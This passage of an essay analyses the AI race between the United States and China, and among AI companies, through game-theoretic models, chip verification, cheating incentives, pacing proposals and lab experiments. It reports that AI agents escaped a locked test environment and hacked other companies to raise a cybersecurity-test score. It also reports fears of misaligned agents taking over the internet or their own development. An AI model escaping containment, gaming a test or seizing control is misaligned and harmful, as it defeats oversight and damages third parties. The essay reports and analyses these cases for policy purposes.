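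Chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them in much the same way. Advanced chips are scarce, only a few companies can make them, and each can do a limited number of calculations per second. Brundage suggests using this limit to account for how a country uses most of its computing power, so that as little as possible remains unaccounted for, or "dark compute".

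Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and a forbidden training run needs 100,000 of them for 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chips, the other 500,000 could finish the run in 18 days. To stretch the run to a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 25,000 chips, or 99.75 percent. If better methods then halved the computing needed, they would have to account for all but about 12,500. Bomb material is easier to police in this respect, because advances in physics don't usually halve the uranium a bomb needs.

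Finding the chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. A data center might be training a banned model or serving ordinary customers, and Brundage thinks that signals visible from outside probably won't reveal which. Special hardware could confirm that a system had stayed within agreed limits without revealing everything else about it, though developers would have to make the hardware secure enough for rivals to trust.

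Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain why closer inspection may be unacceptable. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and are spread across the whole economy. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch a cheat would also learn military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to mark military AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might help limit AI weapons, but it would not stop a race to build a civilian superintelligence that an army could later use.

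Biological weapons programs are also hard to detect, and the Soviet Union hid its own inside supposedly civilian institutes. Frontier AI development is easier to monitor than a germ laboratory because it still needs huge data centers and a lot of electricity, but it is harder to monitor than a missile field because a data center looks the same whatever its chips are calculating.

### How fast a cheat could pull ahead

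Checks can be slower when cheating brings little advantage. A country that hid 100 extra warheads under New START would have had about 6 percent more than the treaty allowed, and its rival's submarines would have been just as safe. Hidden warheads would matter much more if both countries had agreed to own none. A ban on superintelligence would be like an agreement to own no warheads, because the first superintelligence built might be the only one that mattered.

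In the example based on RAND's repeated game, cheating was the better choice if AGI had more than about a 56 percent chance of arriving before the other country responded. Suppose a country that cheats has a 1 in 12 chance of building AGI each month, and its rival needs three months to notice and react. The cheating country then has a 23 percent chance of building AGI before its rival responds, so the agreement holds. If the monthly chance is 1 in 2, the chance over three months is 88 percent and the agreement fails. Cutting the response time to one month would lower that to 50 percent, just low enough for the agreement to hold. Permanent inspectors could therefore be far more useful than annual visits.

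Brundage suggests responding to violations by cutting off exports of advanced chips, switching off chips remotely, imposing tariffs or embargoes, and, in extreme cases, threatening force. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the offender would have broken a rule that everyone knew in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce later agreements. A published limit on computing power would give MAIM the clearer red line its critics want. But a cutoff of chips would hurt a country that imports them much more than one whose companies design them.

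Governments would also have to agree on the rules before they needed them. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a treaty that took five years to negotiate could not sensibly name particular models or abilities. Limits on chips and computing power would last longer, but negotiators would have to keep lowering them as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power.

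## Do the companies and governments behave as the models assume?

A treaty between two governments would slow the AI race only if those governments controlled it. Most of the models assume they do. Abraham and colleagues, for example, model two identical countries with the same information and the same view of AI's benefits and dangers. Companies in this model make no choices of their own, because each country can always speed up development by moving resources away from safety. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the real contest is several overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, who have different incentives.

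### Companies with customers

Unlike a stockpiled warhead, an AI model can earn money. In the game of building, two states that both arm gain no advantage over each other, so their spending is wasted. Two companies with equally good AI models also gain no advantage over each other, but both still have paying customers. Each would want a better model next year even if nobody believed in superintelligence. Arms makers profit from arms races too, but they sell mainly to governments, which can end a race by buying no more weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would leave most of the demand for AI in place. The AI race therefore depends less on rivalry between states than an arms race does, and it may be harder to stop.

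The benefits of AI also make a pause less attractive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The forum model omits such benefits. Suppose safe AI would bring each side benefits worth 10, whoever built it. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, mutual racing is worth 5 to each side instead of −4.5. Both prefer that to a mutual pause, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a deadlock. With a 20 percent chance, mutual racing is worth −10 even with the benefits, and the game is still a stag hunt.

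A company's owners also bear less of the possible harm than a country does. Suppose a new model would add $50 billion to the value of a company worth $500 billion, but has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do another $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, the owners would gain $22.5 billion, while the country as a whole would lose $27.5 billion. The owners' interests match the country's only if the owners would have to pay for the damage or the disaster would kill them too.

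Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft for a public stock offering, and xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. A company that slowed down alone would have to explain to its investors why its rivals were growing faster.

Employees have a stake in growth too. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees will soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and that employees at the two companies are looking for ways to give money away. But employees can also push for caution. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more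 interested in those practices.

A few people at the top make the biggest decisions. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Their motives may have little to do with national interest. Amodei tells employees to read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. Someone who hopes to be remembered for introducing a dangerous technology safely has a reason to be at the front of the race, and a table of national payoffs doesn't include it.

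Companies also defy their governments. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to refuse the same uses, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. One company's refusal doesn't constrain its government if a competitor will accept the work. In this case, competition among American companies gave their government more freedom to use AI as it liked.

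### What each country is racing toward

The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 made "global AI dominance" the goal and described the race as America's to win. A month later China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan for using AI throughout the economy. It set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

The Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, uses this contrast to explain how China can win. Di thinks Americans are trying to build machines that surpass people because they fear China will do it first, whereas China builds specialized systems that pay for themselves. Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst who introduces the essay, agrees that the Chinese leadership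 has so far favored adoption, but describes Xi Jinping's faith that AI can fix the country's problems as "no less messianic".

Competing for users offers different rewards from racing to superintelligence. No country wins permanently, since one that loses a market this year can win it back with a cheaper product. If China mainly wants users, it may have little desire to build a superintelligence first. The United States may then be racing a rival that isn't trying to win the same race, as it was in 1943, when Germany was no longer making a serious effort to build an atomic bomb.

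But China's emphasis on adoption is weak evidence of what it would do with more computing power, because a government short of chips would stress adoption whether or not it wanted superintelligence. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, although sources define "data center" differently. Chinese companies also build models that are, by some measures, as capable as American ones, so Beijing could change its priorities without starting from nothing.

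Bauschard, who teaches debate and writes about education, objects that people seldom say what a country would be leading in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had more AI in its factories and a stronger robotics industry. The payoffs depend on whether one side can do something to its rival that the rival can't counter, and for how long, which a higher benchmark score doesn't show.

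### Do Washington and Beijing see the same danger?

In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that Chinese President Xi Jinping has taken a more measured tone, saying that AI must develop under human control. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks.

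These statements don't reveal the two leaders' private beliefs. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead becomes more cautious, so Xi would have reason to stress the danger even if he thought it was small. Trump has reason to play it down while the United States is ahead. But the two governments publicly assess the danger differently, and the forum model shows why that matters even if both are sincere.

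Suppose the United States thinks the chance of losing control is 5 percent and China thinks it is 20 percent. As before, winning is worth 10 and losing control −90. Each cell lists the American payoff, then the Chinese payoff, each calculated from that country's own estimate.

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, −10 |
| **The United States builds** | 5, −26 | −4.5, −18 |

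The United States builds no matter what China does. China would pause if the United States did, but because the United States won't, China builds too. Trust can't solve this, because the United States would build even if it were certain that China had stopped. Evidence might solve it, because if American officials were also persuaded that the danger was 20 percent, both countries would be in a stag hunt.

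At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This result is modest but has some importance, because shared information about accidents could narrow the gap between their estimates if each side believed the other's reports.

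Trump said he did not go further because the United States was ahead, by his estimate a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. In the forum model, the clear favorite likewise had no reason to want an agreement when the risk of disaster was 5 percent.

### The calls to slow down

Company leaders were more worried, and a recent incident had alarmed some of them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

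A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case it became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similarly careful terms, saying that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

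Amodei wrote in his September essay that this point had come because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

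He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did.

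Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk said "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Hassabis also expressed support. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord includes no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies build AI, so they could comply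 fully and still race.

In November Amodei outlined a law with stronger requirements, including speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI, and said Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Britain could suffer from an AI disaster as much as any country, but has little chance of dominating the world with AI. Its incentives are therefore close to those of the harmony game, so its support for restraint is sincere but is weak evidence about the leaders in the AI race.

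### What the offers reveal

A company might offer to slow down if others do in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so they have equal reason to propose a binding agreement. If the offers are sincere, they are evidence against a deadlock among the companies. To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, an observer would need to know whether a company would race ahead if it was sure its rivals had slowed down and it faced no penalty for doing so.

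The promise to admit evaluators fits a stag hunt fairly well, since a company that wants a joint slowdown gains by proving that it has slowed down. Amodei's call for legislation looks more like a response to a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint needs penalties. It would also make sense in a stag hunt, because it is harder to be sure that everyone will cooperate when there are more than two companies. If a company has four rivals and each is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all four will is only about 66 percent. In the forum model with an 11 percent risk of disaster, a side had to be about 90 percent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. If one cheat were enough to spoil the pause, each of four rivals would have to be more than 97 percent reliable to reach that threshold.

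Years ago, OpenAI made a stronger promise in its charter, which is quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and help it instead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this sort of withdrawal could make a reckless race safer. But OpenAI would decide for itself which project was safety-conscious and how close it was, so rivals can't count on the promise.

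Amodei's offer also has a limit that neither simple game includes. Bauschard quotes him as arguing that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If American companies were a year ahead and Chinese ones kept up their present pace, the Americans could work at half speed for two years before losing the lead. With a four-month lead, they could slow only to about 83 percent of normal speed over the same period. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, slower American work would slow them too, and the Americans could slow down further without losing the lead. Trump's estimate of the lead, if correct, is a reason to think the United States can safely slow down, although he cited the lead as a reason not to cooperate.

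This resembles the model by Roussel and colleagues in which a leader does best to pause even if the laggard races, because the leader will probably still win. It requires the American companies to trust each other but not China, and the leading American developer's closest rivals are American.

Other motives could explain the same offers. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings that range from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock offering to a warning that doesn't go nearly far enough. Sacks's accusation has some basis in economics, because a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. But limits on the most advanced AI would restrict Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and the company began working with evaluators before any law required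 it to.

Anthropic's releases are harder to reconcile with a slowdown. It released Opus 5.5 less than two weeks after the September essay and Mythos 5.2 in November. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast, and the company did hold back some of Mythos 5.2's skill at AI research. He argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, which he calls the "race to the top", though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's competitors then have to join two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. So far, the companies have paid for some inspection but have not visibly slowed much, as one would expect of players who want an agreement but don't yet have one.

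### China's answer

Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing AI, but in the same essay he also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asked in the ABC News report what cooperation would look like if Washington wants Beijing's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

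China's suspicion has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz summarizes a study that concludes the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that a plan which locks in one country's lead can't look fair to its rivals. According to the same study, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

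For China, a slowdown that preserves the American lead could be worse than a risky race with some chance of catching up. The laggard gambled for that reason in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Chip controls make the problem worse because they lower China's chance of winning whether or not it agrees to slow down. But they also make racing less attractive to China, so the US could offer to ease them in a deal. Washington has shown little interest in doing so. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

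Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement repeats a pattern from the nuclear age. Neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so each gains from a rule about use even if the other is slow to adopt it. But neither has accepted any limit on building more capable systems.

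### Races in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs, which real companies and governments keep private. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment about climate change with the same structure as some AI races. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. All six kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120 by the end, but risked losing it if the fund fell short.

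| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Average kept by a student who gave nothing in a failed group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. At a 90 percent risk, paying made sense only if the others paid too, as in a stag hunt. The higher risk made students more cooperative, but half of the groups still failed, even though everyone knew the odds and the target and could see what the others had paid. At a 10 percent risk, the students also failed to reach the target, but they were better off keeping their money and taking the chance.

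AI developers know much less than the students did. In 2012, the environmental economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a related experiment in which groups usually avoided disaster if they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but almost always failed if they knew only a range. Nobody knows how much caution would be enough to keep control of a superintelligence, so each developer can hope that the present amount is enough.

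In the 2026 experiment on idealized AI races, people also took more risks when they fell behind. Simulation games provide more detailed but less reliable evidence. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators saw players repeatedly negotiate international agreements and then struggle to make them last, and they saw company and national interests diverge. These are facilitators' impressions, however, and the game's designers decided how dangerous its AI would be, while the players knew that nobody would die if they lost.

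### Does calling it a race create one?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if there isn't one. They thought such talk encourages developers to cut corners on safety, makes rivals less willing to talk to each other, and may start the race it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was in an all-out race with the United States for superintelligence.

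In some of the games, talk of a race could lead both sides to build. In the forum model with a 20 percent risk of disaster, a side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below five ninths, or about 56 percent. If talk of a race raised both sides' estimates from 40 to 60 percent, both would build. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk would change nothing, because both sides would build anyway. People who worry about the rhetoric are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that the race is something like a stag hunt.

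Talk can also lead to conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Mowshowitz supports chip controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

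One reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models on a large scale, and both militaries want AI. Bauschard criticizes the race narrative but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Kennedy's talk of a missile gap helped build support for more missiles, but the Soviet Union would have been a rival anyway.

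This reply is right about the rivalry but doesn't show that its intensity is fixed. Hatz describes another scholar's work on the race to the Moon, which highlights how far prestige drove the two superpowers. Being first to the Moon was valuable largely because people around the world saw it as a contest between two systems. Politicians who describe every new AI model as a victory for one country over the other can make winning more valuable in the same way, even if the model gives neither country power over the other.
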